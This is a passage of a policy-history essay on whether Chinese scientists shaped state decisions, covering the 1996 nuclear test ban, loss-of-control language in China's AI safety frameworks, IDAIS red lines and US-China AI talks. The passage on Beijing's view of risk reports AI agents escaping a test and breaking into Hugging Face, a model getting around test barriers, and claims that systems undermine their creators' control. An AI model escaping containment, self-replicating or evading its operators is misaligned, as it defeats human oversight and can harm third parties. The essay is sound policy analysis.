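At the negotiations in Geneva, China demanded an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those used for excavation. It also held out over inspections. Gill and Medeiros suspect that these demands helped gain time for the test programme. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and it soon gave way on its main objections. Other governments also tried to protect their weapons. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the negotiations, reported that Britain and France had wanted permission for safety tests in exceptional circumstances.

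China exploded its last declared nuclear device on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium on testing within hours. The announcement included a long tribute to the scientists, workers and soldiers of the weapons programme. China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

### Did Chinese officials learn or adapt?

In *Learning versus adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had changed their beliefs about security or only their behaviour. Officials have learned if they come to believe that limits on weapons can make China safer even while restricting its power. They have adapted if they still think security depends on having more power than rivals, but accept a limit because outside pressure has made refusing too damaging. If that pressure disappeared, officials who had learned would still see a reason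 not to test, while those who had adapted might resume testing. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of the change.

Zhu is the best example of possible learning. In Irvine he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. In a paper the next year, he and a co-author wrote that a new weapon usually starts another round of the arms race, and that scientists could show leaders when countermeasures would make the weapon pointless. This resembled the argument American scientists had made to Soviet colleagues about missile defence, and was very different from Zhu's 1963 report. But also in 1992, he and others persuaded the government to accelerate testing. He may have held both views sincerely, since a scientist can dislike arms races and still want his own country to finish its tests before a ban. His remarks in Irvine were also close to existing Chinese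 policy, since China had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant, attended both meetings in 1988 and later served in the Chinese delegation in Geneva. In January 1994 she wrote that a complete test ban would be "an inevitable development". This is the clearest connection between the talks and the negotiations, although predicting a ban does not show that she wanted one. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, written for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, she attributed the decision to sign to China's long-standing support for nuclear disarmament, the trend towards cooperation, and the need for peace while the economy grew. She added that China already had an effective force for self-defence.

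Sha described a real argument about beliefs, but it concerned a related treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments had to renew in 1995. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), he recalled a struggle between "old school" and "new school" views. Just before the renewal conference, he said, Beijing decided to support an extension of only 25 years, and he persuaded it to accept an unlimited one. He argued that a time limit would encourage other states to prepare their own weapons, which suggests that he saw a shared interest in restraint. He also argued that China should not oppose the many developing countries that wanted an unlimited extension, a concern about China's reputation. This account depends on Sha's word, and he credits himself with changing Beijing's position.

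The evidence for adaptation is stronger. The Chinese government tested faster as the deadline approached and gave up its main objections only when it had nearly finished testing. In another 1996 article, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, Johnston described Chinese preferences on arms control as "relatively fixed or constant". In 2002, Kulacki heard a veteran of the test programme tell colleagues that the superpowers had wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage over China. Zhu had said much the same about the 1963 treaty, and at least one senior weapons scientist evidently still held that view.

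Johnston later argued in *Social States* (2008) that a government can also adapt out of concern for its image, accepting a limit without being persuaded that it makes the country safer. That motive fits the test ban better than economic pressure does. Japan suspended grants only after China had promised to finish the treaty, and it never cut off the much larger loans. So most of the leadership probably adapted, mainly to protect China's standing, while a few specialists may have learned.

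### What the scientists achieved

Chinese weapons scientists had excellent access to the leadership. They persuaded the leaders to speed up testing in 1986 and again in 1992. Panofsky's arguments reached Zhu, but nobody has shown that they led Zhu to recommend a test ban to the leadership.

There is little evidence that the leadership adopted ideas from the talks. Panofsky believed the talks had probably helped persuade Beijing to accept the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but China was still demanding the right to conduct them in 1996. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had argued with Panofsky about such explosions, changed his mind, but said it was because he had recognised the pollution they would cause. Richard Garwin, another member of the American committee, listed China's signature of the test ban among the talks' achievements. Wang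 says only that the talks may have helped. The government never obtained the quota that one of its scientists had preferred.

The ban was nevertheless a real constraint on China. Sun Xiangli, a physicist at a weapons institute, argued in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) that it constrained China more than it did the other nuclear states. She had a professional interest in stressing the ban's effect, but the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, which supports her argument. In 1999, the Chinese government said that it had mastered smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, China gave up less in 1996 than the laboratories claimed, but the government was denying that it had stolen American designs and so had a reason to give an early date.

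CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, notes that American experts often say China sees no value in agreements that limit its own forces. The test ban is a good counterexample, but the treaty was still not formally in force on its thirtieth anniversary, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). China had insisted that it take effect only when every state capable of testing had joined. Several have not, and China itself has signed but not ratified. Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*, blamed the US Senate for refusing to ratify and predicted that China would ratify if the United States did.

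The United States now disputes whether China has kept its promise. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, describes an American official's accusation that China secretly tested a device on 22 June 2020 and muffled the explosion. China denies it. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, gives the estimated yield as equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive, roughly one three-thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. He adds that international experts found the evidence difficult to assess. If the accusation is true, China broke the treaty, but it has still not carried out the full-scale tests its laboratories wanted.

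### Scientists outside the weapons programme

China's leaders chose restraint in 1996 while the weapons laboratories asked for more time, whereas in the Soviet cases it was usually the scientists who asked for restraint and the leaders who refused. Scientists with inside access do not always use it to argue for caution, because their careers, budgets and sense of duty all depend on the programme.

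But the insiders knew which tests they needed, and once those were complete, a ban constrained China less. By finishing their work early, they may have made the treaty easier for the leadership to accept, although that was not why they asked for the tests. An outsider who wants to limit a weapon, such as a university professor, cannot tell the leader what the armed forces still need or promise that they will manage without it.

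Outsiders took part in the debate. In 1993 Shen Dingli, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published an article on how President Bill Clinton's policy might affect Chinese testing and what China could do about it. No known evidence connects the article with the government's decision. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had considered itself the wrong partner for Panofsky, and the group that eventually met him regularly was made up of state employees working under Zhu.

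Outsiders may have a better chance of influencing diplomats than the military. The Foreign Ministry won in 1996 with arguments about reputation and economic growth, which outsiders can make without access to secret designs. A draft treaty, a public deadline and the fact that four other nuclear powers had already stopped testing also helped. Without similar pressure from abroad, Chinese diplomats would find it much harder to overrule the armed forces on the advice of civilian scientists.

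## Whether Chinese AI scientists' warnings changed rules for civilian AI

Yao, Xue and their colleagues should find it easiest to change policy on civilian AI, because the officials who write the rules consult professors and don't need the military's agreement. Between 2021 and 2026, the idea that people might lose control of an AI system spread from a technical paper by Gao Wen to the internet regulator's frameworks, and then to a speech by Xi. But there is no public record of the Chinese state stopping or delaying a model because of this risk.

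### Gao's paper and the first official texts

In their 2021 paper, Gao and his co-authors used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway self-improvement they feared. Researchers elsewhere had described the danger for years, but Sheehan thinks the paper was notable because of Gao's standing with the government. Party leaders already used a stock phrase about "controllable" AI, but Sheehan thinks they meant the state's control over the technology, not the risk that operators might lose control of a system.

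The norm on human control that Xue's committee published in September 2021 had no legal force, and the binding rules dealt with other problems. The CAC issued regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it and six other agencies issued rules for chatbots and other generative AI. Companies had to assess the safety of their services, mainly to keep politically sensitive or otherwise harmful material from spreading.

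On 18 July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He also asked countries to prevent risks beyond human control, according to MIRI. Zeng Yi, the AI ethics researcher, briefed the same meeting and warned of human extinction. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which echoed the norm from Xue's committee, followed in October.

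### What the scientists signed

The IDAIS statements are not binding, even on the signatories' own employers. At the first dialogue, in October 2023, the senior Chinese signatories were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist turned investor. They and their Western colleagues asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, define "red lines", and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one.

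In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists proposed red lines for AI. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. Nor should a system help people to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers about its ability to do any of these things. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed again, and Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, also signed.

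Xue and Fu were among the scientists who signed a statement in Venice in September 2024. The group warned that losing human control of AI could be catastrophic for everyone, and asked governments to set up bodies to detect and respond to AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They wanted developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it, and asked governments for red lines that other countries could verify. Tsinghua announced in June 2026 that its experts had signed a fifth statement, in London.

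### The party's decision and the regulator's frameworks

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In one clause of a long decision, it called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

Since *anquan* can mean safety or security, the clause could have been about censorship, but Sheehan argues from its position in the document that it was not. The drafters put it in a passage on threats to public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and covered AI-generated content in a different section. Official commentaries were less clear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while a *People's Daily* article called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models. The clause tells officials to build an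 oversight system but gives companies no duties.

The party began drafting the decision in late 2023 and was still drafting it in March 2024, when the IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing. The drafters could have heard about the red lines, but no account from either side confirms that they did.

Two months after the plenum, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was the first time China included an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. They also proposed that the state should register systems whose computing power or reasoning ability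 exceeded a certain threshold.

In September 2025, the committee expanded the framework to include a scenario in which an AI's intelligence makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before the AI begins to seek power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert later explained in a commentary on the CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

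The third version came out on 14 September 2026. The News International reports that it covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks that use the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI. Gao had written about the same danger five years earlier. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, a researcher said that companies should evaluate themselves, outside bodies should verify the results, and regulators should make spot checks. An official from one of the CAC's technical centres said in the same report that China still lacked regular specialist testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

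All three versions of the framework are advisory, and ignoring them carries no penalty of its own. Companies still have a reason to follow them, because the CAC also decides whether companies may offer their services to the public.

The regulator came closer to imposing duties on companies in May 2026, when it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so they seem to have had in mind an agent that damages a company's accounts rather than one that seizes power. Chinese regulators usually put duties with penalties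 into texts called "measures" or "provisions", and use guidelines to tell companies what officials expect.

Xi's language changed between his two main speeches on the subject. State media's account of his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo contains no mention of loss of control. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Specialists had put the principle of preventing loss of control into the regulator's framework ten months earlier. On this point, the party leader took up the specialists' language, as scientists would hope.

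| Date | Text | Wording on control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Paper by Gao and colleagues | A self-improving system would end in catastrophe without countermeasures | None |
| Sept 2021 | Ethical norms, Xue's committee | AI always under human control | Advises |
| 2022–23 | CAC rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Mainly about harmful or politically sensitive content | Binds companies |
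| July 2023 | Ambassador's UN statement | No "runaway wild horse" | Diplomatic |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI always under human control | Diplomatic |
| Oct 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Red lines that trigger immediate shutdown | None |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | No copying or improving itself without human approval, no power-seeking | None |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Oversight systems for AI safety | Instructs officials |
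| Sept 2024 | First CAC framework | AI may copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Advises |
| Sept 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Loss of human control could be catastrophic | None |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | "Unprecedented" risks, early warning | Instructs officials |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Some systems already undermine their creators' control | None |
| Sept 2025 | Second CAC framework | A sudden "leap", "preventing loss of control" | Advises |
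| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control", users decide | Sets expectations for companies |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Measures to "forestall loss of control" | Instructs officials |
| Sept 2026 | Third CAC framework | Agents, recursive self-improvement | Advises |

The rules that clearly bind companies are mostly about content, while the texts about loss of control advise companies or instruct officials.

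### Evidence that the scientists mattered

The order of events supports the view that the scientists had influence. In March 2024 Yao and his colleagues asked for limits on systems that copy themselves or seek power, and six months later the regulator's drafters named both dangers. The scientists had also asked for a register of the most capable models in October 2023, and the drafters proposed one. This second match is stronger evidence, because a government that only wanted to sound responsible could have described the dangers without proposing a remedy.

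However, the match could have other explanations. The United States and the European Union were also using computing-power thresholds by then, and Chinese drafters read foreign regulations closely. "Self-awareness", one of the regulator's four warning signs, was not among the scientists' red lines, so the drafters had at least one other source.

A less famous document is stronger evidence against the idea that the regulator took its list of dangers from IDAIS. At the end of February 2024, the same standards committee published technical requirements that regulators use when they review new chatbot services. Most of the requirements are about content, but the committee also advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It warned about the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The scientists met in Beijing about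 ten days later and agreed on nearly the same list of red lines.

So the committee cannot have copied the Beijing statement. Both groups were probably using the same international research, which Chinese scientists had been explaining within China for the previous year. In June 2023, for example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on the safety of advanced AI, with prominent Chinese and Western researchers. An official in the audience would have heard most of these ideas months before any Chinese scientist signed an IDAIS statement.

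The Venice meeting had even less influence on the first framework. The committee published the framework on 9 September 2024, the day after the meeting ended and a week before the scientists released their statement.

Xue led the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, but other people wrote the later frameworks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two organisations that worked on the 2026 version, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, both part of the regulator's own system. It also mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. Colleagues of Yao or Xue may have been among these participants, but this is a guess based on CnAISDA's membership, which includes the obvious candidates.

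### Other places officials could have found the idea

Foreign policy is another possible source of the framework's language. The official announcement of the 2026 framework describes the first two versions as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic document, and the third as a response to new trends in AI and new safety challenges. China had strong diplomatic reasons to adopt this language. It signed the declaration at the British AI summit in November 2023, and Sheehan points out that Chinese officials worried about being left out of international rule-making.

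Diplomacy explains the general phrases well, since any government can easily promise to keep AI under human control. But it does not explain why a standards committee would write about self-replication in a technical document for chatbot developers, which few foreigners would read. The initiative also took its main phrase from Xue's committee, or at least used it after the committee did, so in this case a scientist's idea may have reached the regulator through foreign policy.

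The security services are another possible source. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC runs. He warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, Reuters reports. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also called for a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and for faster progress on specific AI laws.

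A spy chief and a group of computer scientists were both asking for "early warning", so Xi's use of the phrase is even weaker evidence that he was listening to the scientists.

By then, incidents involving American models had given Chinese officials much more vivid evidence than any joint statement could. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm" that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, an app people in China use for much of daily life. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, concludes that the hacking ability of top models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers, and that Chinese policymakers had until then been more concerned with deepfakes and child safety.

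Chinese readers could also follow the American debate without Yao's help. In September 2026 the financial site Wallstreetcn published 杨's *AI面临失控？*, which summarized a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki expected that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves, and he wanted laboratories to slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards.

The hacking incidents probably explain why the 2026 framework covers cyberattacks by advanced models, and perhaps why Xi spoke more urgently that summer. They cannot explain the 2024 warnings, because they had not happened yet. Political security doesn't explain those warnings either, since a regulator worried mainly about rumours about the leadership would have little reason to bring up self-replicating AI. The most convincing source for the 2024 texts is research on advanced AI, which Chinese scientists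 were best placed to bring to the regulator's attention. The evidence for influence by the scientific community as a whole is much stronger than the evidence for Zhang Ya-Qin's claim about the IDAIS statements.

### The refusal of September 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, dismissed the idea and said all sides should promote open and inclusive development, Xinhua reported.

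State media were blunter, with a *Global Times* editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The paper's reporters accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance, pointing out that they were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares (Global Times, *GT Economic Investigates*, 2026). In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China.

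Chen's essay, which was in the news the same week, describes innovation as the main driving force and security as the minimum requirement, according to Cowhig's partial translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen lists six risks. The first is political security, where he warns that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. China Daily's long summary of the essay does not mention AI escaping its operators' control. If Chen's ministry has more influence than the science ministry's advisers, as seems likely, most of what China spends on AI *anquan* may go to protecting the party.

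The government has also set targets for spreading AI, but none for making it safe. The "AI+" plan sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Local officials whom Beijing judges by such targets have a strong incentive to install agents quickly, including the kind at risk of an "operational loss of control".

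The plan is weaker evidence against restraint than it looks, because it concerns how widely people use AI rather than how powerful the largest models become. China has not forbidden its companies to train a system that improves itself, but it could do so and still put ordinary agents in every factory.

### Refusing a slowdown while taking the danger seriously

Some analysts think the refusal is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. His best evidence is that the standards committee published its third framework, with its passage on recursive self-improvement, on the same day that Guo dismissed the call for a slowdown.

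Amodei's terms also made his proposal very hard for Beijing to accept. The News International reports that he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips" to China. Even a Chinese official who was terrified of losing control of AI could reasonably have rejected a slowdown that kept China behind the United States.

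Even the hostile coverage was compatible with this reading. The *Global Times* reporters accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate and needed global discussion. Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the same paper, quotes an expert who argued that no winner of the race could escape the risks. Later that month Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

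The reply is right that China could reject Amodei's plan and still fear what he fears, much as Khrushchev could reject the Western draft of August 1962 and still want an end to testing. But China could also reject the plan because it isn't very worried. Looking at what China did in areas where no American was asking for anything helps distinguish between these explanations.

In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the barriers of a test environment. This was a small example of what drafters for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had been warning about for two years. The model's behaviour harmed nobody, but the CAC could have used the case to apply the principle of "preventing loss of control" to a Chinese company without conceding anything to Washington. There is no public sign that it restricted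 the model or ordered Moonshot to fix it, though it may have acted in private.

Chinese scientists were divided about restraint by the end of the year. On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published new essays disclosing that their companies had slowed some of their work. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao replied that "development is paramount", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller account of the forum. Both articles rely on the *South China Morning Post*'s coverage of the panel.

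Gao did allow an exception for systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which he thought should be restricted. He had raised the same worry in his 2021 paper, and it is close to the red line on self-improvement that Yao signed in Beijing. Gao therefore seems to have kept his view of the danger while opposing any general slowdown.

Xue, who chaired the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If he is right, Gao's exception has the same problem, because a government that restricts only the dangerous systems may discover too late which ones they were. Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for innovation. That would be a big change, because aviation regulators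 certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and no Chinese agency yet certifies that a model will stay under control.

These men spoke at a public forum after the foreign ministry had announced its position, so their remarks are weak evidence of what they would tell Xi in private. But if Gao gives the same advice in private, the computer scientist with the best-known access to China's leaders is not asking them to slow down.

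### How far the warnings got

Chinese scientists had access to the people who regulate civilian AI. Xue ran a ministry's committee, and the drafters of the later frameworks consulted research institutes. It is still unknown whether anyone warned Xi personally about loss of control.

The leadership and its regulators also adopted the scientists' ideas. They now repeat specific claims about self-replication, power-seeking and self-improvement that Chinese scientists were making earlier. Officials have since had more reasons to care about AI, both from the security ministry and from news from America. These later alarms may have strengthened the policy, but they did not start it, because the scientists' ideas were already in official texts by 2024.

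There has been much less binding restraint. The 2026 guidelines on agents probably make development somewhat slower and more expensive, because systems that people can interrupt are harder to build. But companies would want many of these safeguards anyway, because customers dislike agents that delete their files. In 2024, the regulator's drafters proposed a register of the most capable models, which would have been a more serious constraint, but no published rule has created it. Registration under China's existing system depends mainly on whether a service could influence public opinion.

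The signatures have not restrained the companies either. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the red line against systems that improve themselves without human approval. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Zhang's co-founder, Tang Jie, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence. Tang also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, and the red line permits self-improvement that people approve. But Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, and no leading Chinese company has announced anything similar.

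A law could turn some of the advice into duties, but progress has been slow. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Chen also wanted specific laws. Chinese scientists will have a much better claim to have restrained the state's own AI industry if a future law lets regulators refuse a model because it can copy itself or evade its operators, and regulators use that power against a company such as Moonshot or Zhipu.

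## Military AI and the official talks with the United States

A Chinese AI law would bind companies but probably not the armed forces. The best-known statements on military AI that Xi has joined came out of meetings with American presidents. The Chinese and American governments discussed AI at least six times between May 2024 and November 2026. The people named on the Chinese side in published accounts are politicians and officials, not Yao, Xue or Zhang Ya-Qin.

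| When and where | Named on the Chinese side | Outcome | Do the two governments' accounts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Foreign ministry officials | No published agreement | Nothing to compare |
| November 2024, Lima | Xi | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| May 2026, Beijing | Xi | A government dialogue on AI | Yes, though only the Americans described its purpose |
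| 20 September 2026, New York | Vice Premier He Lifeng | First AI talks under the trade mechanism | Yes |
| Late September 2026, Washington | Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, except for the name of the technology |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi | People involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent | No |

### Geneva and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

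President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department brought technical experts to discuss military uses of AI. China instead sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

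Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. No scientist is known to have belonged to it. Xue's institute may have helped prepare the delegation, since the ministry often relies on it for expertise, but there is no evidence that it did. The two sides published no agreement and held no second round of talks.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, and neither credited a scientist. A newsletter on Chinese AI safety, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats the statement as a product of the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander instead see two parallel declarations. In their view, each government already thought the policy sensible, neither made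 its promise depend on the other's, and officials negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Beijing probably gave up no weapon or capability by making the statement, because China had no known plan to let a computer launch its missiles. The statement also did not revive nuclear diplomacy. Officials from the two countries had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Beijing declined to continue because Washington was sending arms to Taiwan.

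The wording also leaves AI a large role. Suppose one program reads satellite data and reports that twenty missiles will land in twelve minutes, and another recommends a response. The president has four minutes to think, accepts the recommendation and orders a launch. He made the decision himself, so he has kept to the 2024 statement, even if the first program was wrong and no missiles were coming.

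Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has proposed that China and the United States go further by agreeing on red lines and on detailed ways to assess the risks, the newsletter reports. He would also extend the 2024 statement to Britain, France and Russia, but he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic.

### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

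The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI. He did not describe its agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

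Chinese scholars had been asking for something like this. In January Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for the official talks to resume. In February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a security conference in Munich. But MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and would not be released publicly. Anthropic then refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The scholars had a proposal ready when the opportunity came, as Evangelista's theory would predict. But Mythos gave both governments a reason to talk whether or not anyone had listened to Zhao or Fu.

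American analysts disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that placed some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on autonomous military escalation and other subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both men expected too much. They wanted technical experts from the two governments to share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. This would give scientists more to do than a negotiation would, but it wouldn't require either state to make concessions.

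MacCarthy and Schonander also reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office. Beijing instead gave the subject to He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States. He met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI and names nobody else in the Chinese delegation. Other officials presumably came with him, so he may have had a technical adviser.

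China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. This made AI part of a series of talks that both leaders wanted to continue. But it was an odd setting for military AI, because neither He nor the commerce ministry has authority over what the Chinese armed forces buy.

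After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical in substance but give the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. The State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

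Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That might cover an AI agent that breaks into a power company but not one that escapes from a laboratory test and harms nobody, even though safety researchers would very much want to know about the escape.

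The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The announcements don't link this work to the AI channel, though officers might need both kinds of communication if an AI-controlled drone fired on a ship by mistake.

Washington was as wary of commitments as Beijing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese scientist who persuaded Xi to offer a real limit on AI would still have needed an American government willing to accept one.

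### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI.

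AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the rule in three ways in the same interview. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side would launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

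If people had to take part in every decision, neither China nor the United States could use a drone that picks its own targets. If a person only had to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could order an attack and let a thousand drones choose what to hit. This weaker requirement would restrain almost nothing, because armies already have people order their major operations.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them.

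Xi may have accepted the military rule, and his officials may have left it out of the Chinese summary. Such summaries are selective, and this one mentions AI only briefly. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military agreement, which he was presenting as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because Beijing was willing to publish a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024. It therefore had no fixed objection to announcing a military commitment it had made.

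Xi's phrase, which he used in a conversation with the American president in Shenzhen, also closely resembles the 2021 norm from Xue's committee. But the committee wrote about civilian AI, and nothing in the Chinese account suggests that Xi was applying the phrase to the armed forces.

On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments had promised another exchange under the new dialogue by the end of November. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese report mentions a separate session, so the summit may have been that exchange.

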